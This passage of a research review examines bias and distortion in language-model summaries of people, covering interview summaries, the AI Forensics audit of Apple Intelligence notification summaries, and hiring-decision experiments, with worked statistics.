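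Stereotyping is a better explanation for two other examples. One Black interviewee grew up in Black communities and had few positive encounters with white people, which a model turned into a "hatred for white people". The model hallucinated this hatred, and it makes the story darker. The summary that reduced a man's whole life to addiction also left out his early success at school, which a model that always preferred uplifting plots would have kept. These are single examples, though, and neither shows that the model would have treated a white man's interview differently.

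The third explanation is that models avoid certain subjects. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that safety training may be why the abuse disappeared. Rettberg (2026) describes a similar case in fiction in *LLMs are metaphor machines*. When language models retold a Norwegian folk tale whose original versions strongly imply rape, they left out the rape but exaggerated the cannibalism. The models were evidently willing to be gruesome, so what they left out depended more on the subject than on how unpleasant it was. But avoidance can't explain everything, because developers don't train models to avoid mentioning that somebody's brother died, and the murdered father was mentioned.

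People avoid these subjects too. In *Who has to tell their trauma story* (Delker, Salton and colleagues, 2020), 1,872 American adults read first-person accounts of traumatic events. The readers thought stories of sexual violence would be harder to tell than stories of accidents, illness or disasters, and they liked the tellers less, even when the story ended in growth. A model could have learned from human writing to avoid these subjects before any safety training. Comparing summaries from the same model before and after fine-tuning would help show where the avoidance came from.

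The model's flat report of a murder may be a matter of tone, much as the emotional posts in Ghafouri and Ferrara's long chains became calmer. According to *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), training on human preferences improves accuracy but weakens emotional language. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in current products that summarize news. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, they examined 41,331 summaries from three browsers. Anger became weaker in 56% of cases where the article expressed it, and appeared in 2% of summaries of articles without it. For fear, the figures were 21% and 12%. Making a summary of a murder neutral is different from turning it into a story of growth.

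The prompt probably also caused some of the cheerfulness. A model asked to explain how someone finds meaning, and then to list their values, will naturally write about resilience and family. A brother's death does not fit in a list of values. Summarizing the same interviews with a plain request for the main events would show how much the prompt contributed.

Delker and colleagues' materials would be a good basis for a test to distinguish between the explanations. They wrote accounts of six traumatic events, each with a negative ending and two kinds of positive ending. A researcher could insert each version into the same life story, long enough that the model has to choose what to keep, and also vary the person's stated race and gender.

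| Change to the story | Result if models prefer a typical life | Result if models stereotype | Result if models avoid subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at the end becomes lasting suffering | The suffering drops out or turns into growth | Little difference overall | Little difference |
| A car accident becomes a sexual assault | Little difference | Little difference overall | The assault drops out, but the accident stays |
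| The stated race or gender changes | Little difference | The themes or events change | Little difference |

More than one explanation could be right. The results for Black men hint at a mixture, in which the model has a typical happy plot and applies it more readily to some people than to others.

### Flattened people

Researchers often say that language models "flatten" people, meaning that the models lose what distinguishes one person from the rest of a group. Most of the evidence comes from generated personas, where the model gets a description of someone and guesses how that person would answer new questions. A summarizer already has the person's own words, so personas can show what a model expects of people but are poor evidence of how often its summaries will be wrong.

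Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tried to separate flattening toward the model's typical person from flattening toward a demographic group. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to over 500 questions and had it imitate that person in 19 new studies. They also ran it with only the person's demographic details, and with no personal information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full imitations differed from the real people by 0.252 on average. The imitations differed from the answers with no personal information by only 0.175, which suggests a pull toward the model's typical person. They differed from the demographic answers by 0.132.

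Peng and colleagues interpret that last figure as stereotyping. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full description also includes the demographic details, so the two sets of answers should be fairly close anyway. A better test would be to give the model a person's real answers with someone else's race or gender.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out more exactly what goes missing. They split each answer into four parts:

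$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer} + \text{person} + \text{person on this question} + \text{noise}$$

The "person" part is someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The next part is their particular quirks, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro. In a survey that asked people the same questions twice, these quirks made up 55% of the variation around the average answer, and general tendencies only 6%. The model recovered about a third of the general tendencies but a tenth of the quirks. In a second dataset, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning made the answers in that dataset almost as varied as real people's, but they matched each person's quirks less well than before. Likewise, the differences between summaries may not reflect the differences between the people they describe.

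Flattening doesn't always produce stereotypes. In *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026), frontier models took on written personas and chose between ways of splitting subtitles into lines. Some real people picked the better split 23% of the time and others picked it every time, but these individual differences disappeared among the personas. Most differences between groups disappeared too, whereas stereotyping would have exaggerated them.

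There is less evidence from real interviews, but some of it comes from a recent model. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 find themes in interviews with 31 disabled students who had tried out robots and voice assistants. A human researcher made "power dynamics" one of five main themes, but Claude spread those remarks over three themes, none of them about power. When one student worried that robots might have hidden "sexism, racism, and ableism", the human labeled this as concern over ableism and other biases, while Claude labeled it only as concern about bias and discrimination.

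The researcher who rated this label gave it a high risk of bias because it left out the word "ableism". That seems harsh, since "discrimination" covers all three of the student's worries, but the general word does hide the one most relevant to a study of disability. A program that compared the human and machine labels had scored this pair as the most similar of all. Only one person rated the labels, and only for six remarks.

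*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) likewise found that GPT-4o's themes were more general than those of human researchers, who kept closer to specific emotional experiences. But *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers*, which used 30 Japanese interviews, found that human analysts, like ChatGPT, were less consistent in finding themes that came up in fewer than nine interviews.

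*Topic-Aware Summarization of Lived Health Care Experiences* (Bilalpur, Hamm and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result. The much larger 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 summarized health care stories from 50 Black Americans, first one story at a time and then by topic. GPT-4 rated the topic summaries as highly accurate and free of fabrication, and two human experts mostly agreed on the four topics they checked. However, the ratings compared the topic summaries with the summaries of individual stories, not with what people had originally said. If the summary of a story had left out a brother's death, its absence from the topic summary would not have counted as an omission.

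## Phone notifications that fill in who did what

Psychologists and social workers ask for the summaries they read, but Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, summarizes incoming notifications on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs without the owner asking, before anyone opens them. The original message is often only a sentence or two, so there isn't much to leave out, but the model can still attribute an act to one person when the message left open who did it. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit by the nonprofit AI Forensics, found that Apple's model often did this and that its guesses tended to follow stereotypes.

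### False headlines and a suspension

Apple's summaries were already known for mixing people up. In December 2024, days after the British launch, one turned a BBC News alert into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself." Mangione was alive and in custody over the shooting of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. The BBC complained to Apple. According to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*, another summary reported that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the *New York Times* article was about a warrant for his arrest.

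MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) describes two more errors from a single day in January 2025. One summary called Luke Littler the world darts champion before he had played the final. Another said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, but the article was about a Brazilian player.

Apple first promised clearer labels, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, and then suspended the news summaries, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. They returned in September 2025 with iOS 26, which lets people turn summaries on or off separately for news, communication and all other apps. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points out that the model still works from an already short notification and can't open the article to check.

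Summaries of private messages continued throughout. A broadcaster can complain when it sees a false headline under its own name, but someone who texts a friend doesn't see the summary on the friend's phone.

### How the audit worked

Since 2025, Apple has given app developers direct access to the language model on its devices through its Foundation Models framework (Apple, 2025). AI Forensics built an app on this framework to give the model, which has about 3 billion parameters, four kinds of text.

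| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 200 invented news stories, each in four versions | Ethnicity kept in 53% to 89% of summaries, depending on the group |
| First names | 200 real BBC headlines | Kept for 80% of women and 69% of men |
| Jobs | About 70,000 invented scenarios with an unclear pronoun | Pronoun assigned to one person in 77% of summaries |
| Other traits | 900 invented scenarios with an unclear link | Link invented in 15% of summaries |

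The fullest account of the method is The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. It puts the total at "more than 10,000" summaries, although one test alone had 70,000 scenarios. The ethnicity test produced 8,000 summaries, because the model summarized each of the 800 versions ten times. If it also summarized each headline ten times, the ethnicity and headline tests and the 900 social scenarios add up to 10,900. The smaller total may therefore leave out the job test, though this is a guess.

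The 70,000 scenarios are probably less varied than readers might expect. A list of 60 jobs gives 3,540 ordered pairs, and combining those with two pronouns and ten sentence patterns would make 70,800 scenarios. If AI Forensics built its set in a similar way, the percentages are precise for the sentence patterns it used but might change with others.

### Whose ethnicity stays in

The ethnicity test was a swap test with four versions of a story that differed only in the protagonist's stated ethnicity. Apple's model kept the ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the person was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. Steen and Markert's odds formula gives an inclusion bias score of about 6.2 for Asian versus white people, far above any in their own news experiment, although that experiment counted mentions of people rather than of ethnicity.

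Ordinary usage could reasonably explain some of the gap, since English-language writers often mention ethnicity only when someone isn't white, and a less common trait tells the reader more. But rarity in the population doesn't fit the order of the groups very well. The model kept "Hispanic" more often than "Black", even though the United States has more Hispanic than Black residents.

Ordinary usage would be a poor excuse in any case, because these stories stated white ethnicity as plainly as any other. Suppose someone's phone summarizes ten reports about white shoplifters and ten about Asian shoplifters, all of which state the ethnicity. At the audit's rates, the summaries would include the ethnicity for about five of the white shoplifters and nine of the Asian ones.

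The test can't show that the model assumes people are white, as AppleInsider interprets the result, because dropping the word "white" is different from guessing that a person of unstated ethnicity is white. It also can't show how often summaries should mention ethnicity. The best summary of most shoplifting stories would probably leave out everyone's ethnicity, but a summary of a story about a racist attack should keep it for everyone involved.

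The first-name result is weaker. Apple's model more often shortened men's names to the surname, and The Decoder notes that research links this form of reference to higher perceived status. But real headlines about men and women differ in other ways. A headline about a president or a football star can use the surname alone because readers already know it, and more of those people are men. Two hundred headlines is also a small sample. If half were about women and each counted once, a gap of 11 points would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. Swapping the first names and pronouns within each headline would make this a much better test.

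### When "she" becomes the nurse

Suppose Mrs Doyle's daughter sends her brother this message: "The surgeon rang the nurse because she had mixed up Mum's tablets." Either woman could have made the mistake, so a notification that reads "Nurse mixed up Mum's tablets" adds a detail that isn't in the message.

The scenarios in the job test worked like this invented message, with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. Apple's model assigned the pronoun to one of them in 77% of summaries, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a surgeon. The second percentage covers only the summaries that made an assignment, so the two have to be multiplied:

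| What the summary did | Calculation | Share of all job summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Made a stereotyped assignment | 0.77 × 0.67 | 52% |
| Made the opposite assignment | 0.77 × 0.33 | 25% |
| Left the question open | 1 − 0.77 | 23% |

About half of the summaries therefore added a stereotype to a text that had none. Another quarter contradicted the stereotype, also without support from the source. If the model had guessed without regard to gender, each kind of assignment would have appeared in about 38.5% of summaries. The systematic distortion is the amount by which stereotyped assignments outnumber contrary ones, while the 77% measures how often the model guesses at all. Correcting only the stereotyping would still leave random, unsupported accusations against nurses and surgeons.

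This is a different fault from the omissions in Rickman's care records, where Gemma left out more of women's illnesses but rarely made one up. A summary without Mrs Doyle's falls is incomplete, and a reader who knows that summaries are incomplete might look for more. "Nurse mixed up Mum's tablets" seems complete. It is a hallucination, but a hard one to notice, since the nurse, the tablets and the mistake are all in the original message. The brother might even open the message afterward and read "she" as the nurse because the notification had already told him so. (ChatGPT did something similar when it retold ambiguous acts as bad ones.)

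Lack of space is a weak excuse for a summary that blames the nurse, because "Mum's tablets mixed up" is both shorter and true.

A better excuse is that the model is making a sensible guess. The Decoder reports that its assignments closely tracked the actual share of women in American occupations. Suppose 90% of nurses and 30% of surgeons are women, and the writer is equally likely to mean either person. Then the probability that "she" is the nurse is

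$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 0.75$$

A model that always chose the nurse would be right three times out of four. But whenever the woman was the surgeon, it would blame or credit a nurse for what the surgeon did. Xu and Griffiths's retellers also accept errors on unusual cases in order to be right more often. That may be fine for guessing a fish's width, but a one-in-four chance of blaming the wrong person is far too high for a notification.

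The match with employment figures also doesn't prove that the model relies on them. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) asked earlier models whom an ambiguous pronoun referred to. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation stereotypically associated with the pronoun's gender. Their choices followed people's beliefs about who does which job more closely than official statistics, and exaggerated the gender differences in both. Those beliefs are strongly correlated with the statistics, so a model that had learned only the stereotypes would still match the statistics fairly well.

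Kotek and colleagues, two of whom worked at Apple, found that the models overlooked the ambiguity 95% of the time but recognized it when explicitly prompted. This suggests an easy remedy, which is to instruct the summarizer to check for unclear references and leave them unclear. It is worth testing whether a 3-billion-parameter model could follow that instruction reliably. Apple or an app's developer would have to add it, since the notification's reader doesn't write the prompt. Asking a model to justify its choice would be less useful, because the explanations in the 2023 experiment were factually wrong.

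### One of two clients

The fourth test covered eight other social dimensions, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. One text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and didn't specify which of them had tested positive. Apple's model wrote that it was the gay client. Another text said that one of two panelists was unfamiliar with the topic, and the model identified that panelist as the one with short stature. Other summaries linked a Syrian student to terrorism and described a pregnant applicant as unfit for work.

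The model invented a link like this in 15% of the summaries, and 72% of the invented links followed a stereotype. AI Forensics gave the same scenarios to Google's Gemma3-1B, a model a third of the size that anyone can download. It invented a link in 6% of summaries, and 59% of those were stereotyped. If each model summarized each of the 900 scenarios once, the counts were roughly these:

| | Apple's model | Gemma3-1B |
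|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped link | 97 | 32 |
| Opposite link | 38 | 22 |
| No invented link | 765 | 846 |

Apple's model therefore added about three times as many stereotyped links as Gemma's, mostly because it guessed more often. There is only weak evidence that its guesses were more stereotyped than Gemma's. Apple's split is far too uneven to be explained by chance. Gemma's 54 invented links split 32 to 22, which is compatible with no stereotyping, since coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

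AI Forensics takes the comparison as evidence that summarizing doesn't have to produce these errors. That is probably right, but Gemma may have avoided them by copying more of the source. A model that copies most of a sentence also copies its ambiguity, so a weak summarizer that barely shortens its source would do very well on this test. Comparing the two models' error rates on summaries of similar length would show whether this explains the difference. The result is also limited evidence about Gemma in general, since a model that leaves pronouns unchanged could still omit a woman's illnesses, as an older Gemma model did.

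### Would it happen to a real message?

AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions", and AppleInsider considers the reliance on ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw in the research. This is a serious objection to using the results to estimate how often real notifications go wrong. The 52% applies only to messages where a pronoun could refer to either of two people and nothing indicates which, and nobody knows how common those messages are.

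Even rare errors could add up. Suppose one message in a thousand is of this kind. Someone whose phone summarized 50 messages a day would get a stereotyped assignment about once every five or six weeks and might never notice. 100 million such people would get about 2.6 million stereotyped assignments a day.

But the ambiguity makes a bias easier to detect. When the text doesn't indicate either person, any consistent preference must come from the model or from something like word order, which researchers can vary. Real messages may also be more ambiguous to a phone than to a person. "She's forgotten them again" is clear to a brother who knows whom his sister is complaining about, but the model may have only the words. The brother would also spot a wrong guess at once, so the greater danger is to people the reader doesn't know, such as the nurse.

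Clear grammar may not fully protect against this either. *GRUFF* (2026) tested language models in German, where articles and nouns often mark gender. The models still tended to associate certain pronouns with certain occupations, sometimes overriding the grammar. The experiment didn't involve summaries, so it doesn't show how often a summarizer would do this, but it is a reason to repeat the audit with sentences that have a right answer.

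AI Forensics may not have tested exactly the same system that writes the notifications. According to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, Apple trained adapters, small sets of additional weights, to specialize its models for tasks such as summarization. An outside app that sends its own request to the general model may therefore get a different summary from the one on a lock screen, and the bias in real notifications could be stronger or weaker than in the tests. The tests therefore don't fully support The Decoder's headline about stereotypes pushed to millions of devices. Sending a few hundred of the scenarios to an actual iPhone as text messages and recording the notifications would be a slow but convincing check.

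### The model has changed since

Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider printed a response from Apple to the audit. On June 8, 2026, four months after the audit was published, Apple (2026) announced a new generation of Apple Intelligence. Apple built the new models with Google. They include AFM 3 Core, a 3-billion-parameter model for its devices, and, for its most capable hardware, a 20-billion-parameter model that uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. The audit tested the older model, so its percentages may not hold for the new ones.

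Apple says it works continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes, but the results it published with the new models included no measurement of bias. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers to its predecessor's on 45.6% of general text prompts and the predecessor's on 23.3%. Apple's graders also assess truthfulness, and a careful grader could catch a summary that made up who did what if the test messages included unclear pronouns. The ethnicity gap would be harder to catch, because a grader who sees a summary that mentions an Asian man's ethnicity can't tell that the model would have left out the word "white" if the same story had been about a white man.

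## People summarized for a hiring or other decision

Two summaries of a person can differ without harming that person, for example if a recruiter would invite the applicant to an interview after reading either one. Rickman's study of care records left open whether Gemma's wording would have changed anyone's care. A few experiments do test the effect on decisions, by having somebody, usually another language model, decide about a person from the summary.

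### Deciding from the summary alone

Huijzer and Chen (2025) ran the most direct test in *Discrimination by LLMs*, a project with UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. They took 70 requests from earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues. In each, someone wants something that another person can grant, such as a mortgage, parole or a scholarship. The requests average 120 words and give reasons for and against granting them.

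Huijzer and Chen varied the person's age (25, 45 or 65), gender and background (European American, African American, Mexican, Dutch, Turkish or Moroccan). Some prompts stated the gender and background, while others only suggested them through a name. They tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch, using 151,200 prompts for direct decisions and 176,400 for summaries.

In the direct task, the model read the full request and answered yes or no. The summary task took longer:

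1. The model summarized the request, twice for each prompt.
2. A script masked the words in the summary that revealed the person's demographics.
3. A model read the masked summary and answered yes or no.
4. Huijzer and Chen compared the probability of a yes across groups.

Because of the masking, a trait could affect the answer only through the facts the summary included and how it worded them. The analysis used a regression of this form for both tasks:

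$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta x + u$$

Here *y* is the probability of a yes, *x* is 1 for the group of interest and 0 for the comparison group, and *u* accounts for some requests being easier to grant than others. If a request has a 50% chance of a yes, a *β* of 0.4 raises it to about 60%, and a *β* of 0.07 to about 52%. The table gives *β* for the versions that stated gender and background, first for the direct decision and then for the decision from the summary.

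| Model and language | African American vs. European American | Women vs. men | Age 25 vs. 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 0.157, then 0.060 | 0.194, then 0.015 | 0.186, then 0.081 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | 0.380, then 0.001 | 0.274, then 0.005 | 0.151, then 0.028 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.327, then −0.001 | 0.107, then −0.003 | 0.235, then 0.011 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | 0.407, then 0.074 | 0.094, then 0.017 | 0.229, then 0.004 |

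When the models decided directly, they favored African Americans, women and younger people. GPT-3.5 was also less likely to approve requests from people with a Turkish background. When the decision was based on a masked summary, almost all of these differences disappeared, and background and gender had no significant effect in either model or language. The summaries also barely differed between groups in length, sentiment or how much wording they shared with the original.

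The only significant result for summaries was an age effect in GPT-3.5's English ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether this effect appeared when the text stated gender and background or when it gave only a name, but that probably doesn't matter. About three of the 64 comparisons would look significant by chance alone, so a single one is no evidence of bias.

The null result is real, but it is narrower than the paper's conclusion that large language models summarize in a relatively unbiased manner. A 120-word text leaves a summarizer little to omit, whereas the portraits in which Gemma treated men and women differently had at least 200 words. The regression also measures only the average shift for each group, so it would miss a summarizer that helped women with half the requests and hurt them with the other half.

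The same regressions suggest a larger problem that the paper does not discuss. For a 65-year-old European American man with a typical request, *β*₀ implies that GPT-4o's chance of answering yes in English was about 88% from the full text and 49% from the summary. In Dutch it fell only from 88% to 80%. Perhaps the English summaries lost some of the reasons in favor, or the masking made the summaries hard to judge. Deciding from unmasked summaries would help show which. If the drop is real, summarizing changed many decisions in the same way for every group, which a swap test can't detect.

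### Instructions to be fair

Huijzer and Chen also tested whether a better prompt reduces bias. They told the models to ignore demographics, reminded them that a decision could badly affect someone's life, or cast them as experts in unbiased judgment. The best prompt combined the rules and the expert role with step-by-step guidance. It cut the gap between the most and least favored groups by about 27% on average. Instructions worked better when the text stated the person's gender and background (an average cut of 15%) than when it gave only a name (9%).

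All these figures are for direct decisions. For summaries, Huijzer and Chen also tried an instruction to use "only sentences or phrases directly taken from the original text." They reported no effect on summaries for this or any other instruction, because they had found so little bias in the summaries to reduce. We therefore still don't know whether staying close to the source's wording makes summaries fairer.

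Copying phrases should prevent most linguistic bias, since the model can't reword "unable" as "despite her limitations," but it does nothing about inclusion bias. The falls summary of Mrs Doyle consists almost entirely of phrases from her record, yet it leaves out her bridge, her cooking and her reason for refusing care.

### Can the test find bias when it is there?

A null result is more convincing if the same method detects bias introduced on purpose. In their study of news summaries, Steen and Markert checked this by asking the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to focus particularly on the women in their gender-swapped articles. Its inclusion bias score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, so the low scores without that request were not due to an insensitive test. Huijzer and Chen report no such check. They could have told a model to stress the arguments against older applicants, then checked whether the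 decisions changed.

Steen and Markert also tested names associated with Black and white Americans. Most of the models showed no inclusion bias. The exception was a version of BART that mentioned people with Black-associated names more often, with a score of 0.17.

*HALF* repeated the gender test on eight models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025. Inclusion bias was still low, from 0.007 for a small Llama to 0.088 for o4-mini. At 0.088, a model that mentioned 50% of the people of one gender would mention about 52% of the other.

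Scores for hallucinated people were much higher. If *p* is the share of hallucinated people who are men, the score is |*p* − 0.5|. The Llama 2 models and their contemporaries scored 0.31 to 0.44. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.50, the maximum, which means that every person it hallucinated whose gender could be identified was of the same gender. The score doesn't account for how many people a model hallucinates, so one man would give the same score as a hundred. Many of the names the older models added came from news they had memorized. They restored Mikhail Gorbachev, for instance, to articles in which his name had been changed. A model is unlikely to have memorized anything about an ordinary job applicant, so this bias may not carry over to résumés.

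### What counts as a meaningful difference

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, studied how language models summarize and rank job applicants. They had Cohere's model Command-R write 525 résumés for 22 professions and added 1,175 from a public collection. They gave each résumé first names typical of white women, Black women, white men and Black men, always with the surname Williams. In another version of the 525 synthetic résumés, Command-R also added awards, clubs and volunteering to suit the applicant's supposed race and gender.

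Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, summarized the résumés in 100 or 200 words. Programs then scored each summary on reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and regard. For each measure, Seshadri and colleagues compared the summaries of two groups with a paired *t*-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference between the two summaries of the same résumé, *s*_d is the standard deviation of those differences, and *n* is the number of résumés. The main result is the share of these tests that were significant, which reached 20% for race and 3% for gender. On average, Mixtral had the highest share for race, at about 17%, and all the models were at or near zero for gender.

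The paper's discussion misreads these percentages when it says that, in the worst case, 20% of the remaining candidates would be depicted "in less preferable ways." The 20% is a share of tests, not of candidates. Each test covers hundreds of candidates and checks only whether their average differs. A difference in either direction counts, so the result can't show who was depicted less favorably. With 525 résumés, an average difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation can be significant, even if it only means that one group's summaries take slightly longer to read.

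Six HR professionals compared 200 pairs of summaries to check that the automated measures matter to employers. Four of them preferred summaries that gave figures for a candidate's achievements, and one preferred summaries without figures. All five measures detected differences between the kinds of summary they compared, so the measures respond to some differences that recruiters care about. But recruiters may not care about every difference the measures detect, and the pairs differed far more than two summaries of the same résumé under different names probably would.

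The 20% also comes from the version with added activities, which changed more than the names. In the paper's example, Latoya Williams volunteers with Black Girls Code and belongs to a Black students' association, while Heather Williams volunteers with Girls Who Code and belongs to a women-in-business society. Faithful summaries of these two résumés should differ. Command-R, which wrote the résumés and the activities, was the only model whose summaries showed no racial differences. In Rickman's study, Llama 3 also helped prepare the test material it summarized, and the study found no bias in its summaries, though this could be a coincidence.

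### Typos, spacing and other names

Any change to a document can alter a model's output, so a fair test of bias should compare the effect of demographic changes with the effect of changes unrelated to demographics. Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison for ranking but not for summaries.

For ranking, the researchers used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and score how closely a résumé matches a job posting. They changed the name on each of the five best-ranked résumés and counted how many dropped out of the top five. On average, 46% did. But swapping one white woman's name for another's had a very similar effect. With one model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top five.

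This makes it hard to attribute the 46% to race or gender alone. But some effects were stronger in one direction. With that same model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the top five synthetic résumés, while the reverse change removed 28%. Ranking may therefore matter more than summarizing in a system like this, because recruiters get no summary of an applicant who drops out of the top five.

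The summaries weren't compared across names associated with the same race, so nobody can say how much of the racial difference came from race. Replacing Heather with Emily might have changed the summaries nearly as much as replacing Heather with Latoya.

### One applicant under eight names

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with a better baseline. The researchers built 1,073 résumés from standard descriptions of American jobs and matched them with real job postings. They gave each applicant eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 wrote 982,656 summaries. These models all date from 2024, two years before the study.

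Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth that explained how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to refer to each applicant as "they" and leave out sensitive attributes. Nghiem and colleagues also ran every name twice to see how much the summaries changed when the name stayed the same.

The factual sentences were stable across groups. Their average length differed by less than one token, and their average sentiment by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fourth sentence varied more, especially in the three open models, where changing the name produced large shifts in wording more often than rerunning the same name did. The shifts can look minor to a human reader. For a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name, and of "staff management" when the same applicant had a Black man's name. A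 program that scores how active and self-directed a person sounds gave the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90. A gap that large seems to reflect quirks in the program as much as differences between the sentences.

To see whether such wording could change a decision, two models rated the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. They read the résumé with its name, the fourth sentence alone, or the full summary. Suppose a score of 6 gets an applicant through, and *k* of the eight versions reach it. The chance that two versions picked at random get different results is

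$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

because eight versions make 28 pairs. If seven versions pass and one fails, the chance is 25%. The table gives the average over 5,000 sets of eight, using Gemma's summaries.

| Judge | What it read | Sets with scores at least 2 points apart | Chance of different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
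| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

With the full summary, about one pair in 23 had different results, although both versions described the same applicant. For GPT-4o-mini, this was slightly fewer pairs than when it read the résumés.

When the judges read the résumés, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence of the summary, GPT-4o-mini's scores showed no significant difference between groups, and Gemma's differences were negligible, probably because the summary left out the name shown on the résumé. For anyone worried about a biased reader, a summary without names could be better than the original document.

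Individual applicants could still gain or lose from the wording. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability" and point out that it violates counterfactual fairness, since the result depends on the name. No group gains or loses on average, so this isn't systematic distortion, and a standard audit that compares group averages would miss it. Huijzer and Chen's regression would have missed it too.

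Much of the instability may come from random variation between runs rather than from names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name made a large difference to the fourth sentence, running the model again with the same name also did. The table's figures mix the two effects, so they don't measure the effect of a name alone. Applicants can still lose interviews because of random variation, but it suggests a simple safeguard. An employer can summarize each résumé twice and send the résumé to a person when the two summaries differ a lot. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would catch about three-quarters of the risky cases, without anyone needing to know the applicant's race.

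Leaving out the fourth sentence might help even more, because an employer who wants the facts of a career doesn't need a model's assessment of how well the career fits the job.

### Why biased ratings do not prove biased summaries

Most audits of hiring models test their ratings or decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for instance, measures gaps in yes-or-no callbacks, using 48,048 pairs of male and female résumés per model for its gender test. A model that marks down women's résumés does not necessarily write worse summaries of them.

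Call the document *d*, the person's trait *a* and the summary *s*. A direct audit measures *P*(yes | *d*, *a*), where the model sees the trait and can respond to it however it likes. If the decision comes from a summary that hides the trait, the probability is

$$\sum_s P(\text{yes} \mid s)\,p(s \mid d, a)$$

When a model only summarizes applicants, a trait such as age matters only if it changes which summaries the model is likely to write. A model could strongly prefer young applicants and still summarize everyone the same way, because summarizing doesn't require it to choose between them. Huijzer and Chen found roughly this pattern in GPT-4o. If the summary reveals the trait, the reader's own bias enters the decision, even when the model has added none.

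*HALF* scored eight models for fairness on several tasks, from 0 to 1 (fairest). GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 for accepting or rejecting job candidates but 0.30 for summarizing news, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.22 for hiring and 0.75 for summaries. Models that were fairer in hiring tended to be less fair in summaries (the correlation was −0.71). With only eight models, and news articles in place of résumés, this is weak evidence of a trade-off between the two kinds of fairness, but it is good evidence against using one score to predict the other.

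Direct ratings also depend heavily on how the researcher asks for them. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, cites a study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and a preference for the first or second option had effects about as large as the demographic ones. Even the direction of bias varies between studies. Huijzer and Chen note that Claude 2 favored African Americans in Tamkin and colleagues' test, as GPT-4o did in their own, while another researcher found that GPT-4 discriminated against résumés with African American and Moroccan names.

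### When a person makes the decision

A language model made the decision in all the experiments above that linked a summary to a decision. People might ignore small differences in wording that change a model's score, or react to ones that don't.

There is good evidence that summaries influence readers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results about disputed public issues. The opinions and intentions of those who also saw an AI summary moved toward its position. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people often didn't notice this influence. Its participants said they relied more on user reviews than on AI summaries, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants said they were. Neither experiment involved decisions about a person.

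The second result is a reason to be cautious about the asylum pilot. The Home Office interviewed 11 officials after the pilot's second phase, and none felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People seem to be poor judges of whether a summary has influenced them, though these officials may have been right.

The Home Office's pilot was too small to show whether AI summaries change asylum decisions. For the most common nationality, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes between officials with summaries and officials without. Across all nationalities, the pilot logged only 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. If about half of all claims succeeded, the two groups' success rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, and a much smaller difference would matter a great deal to the people refused asylum because of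 it.

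## Dropped hedges and dropped limits

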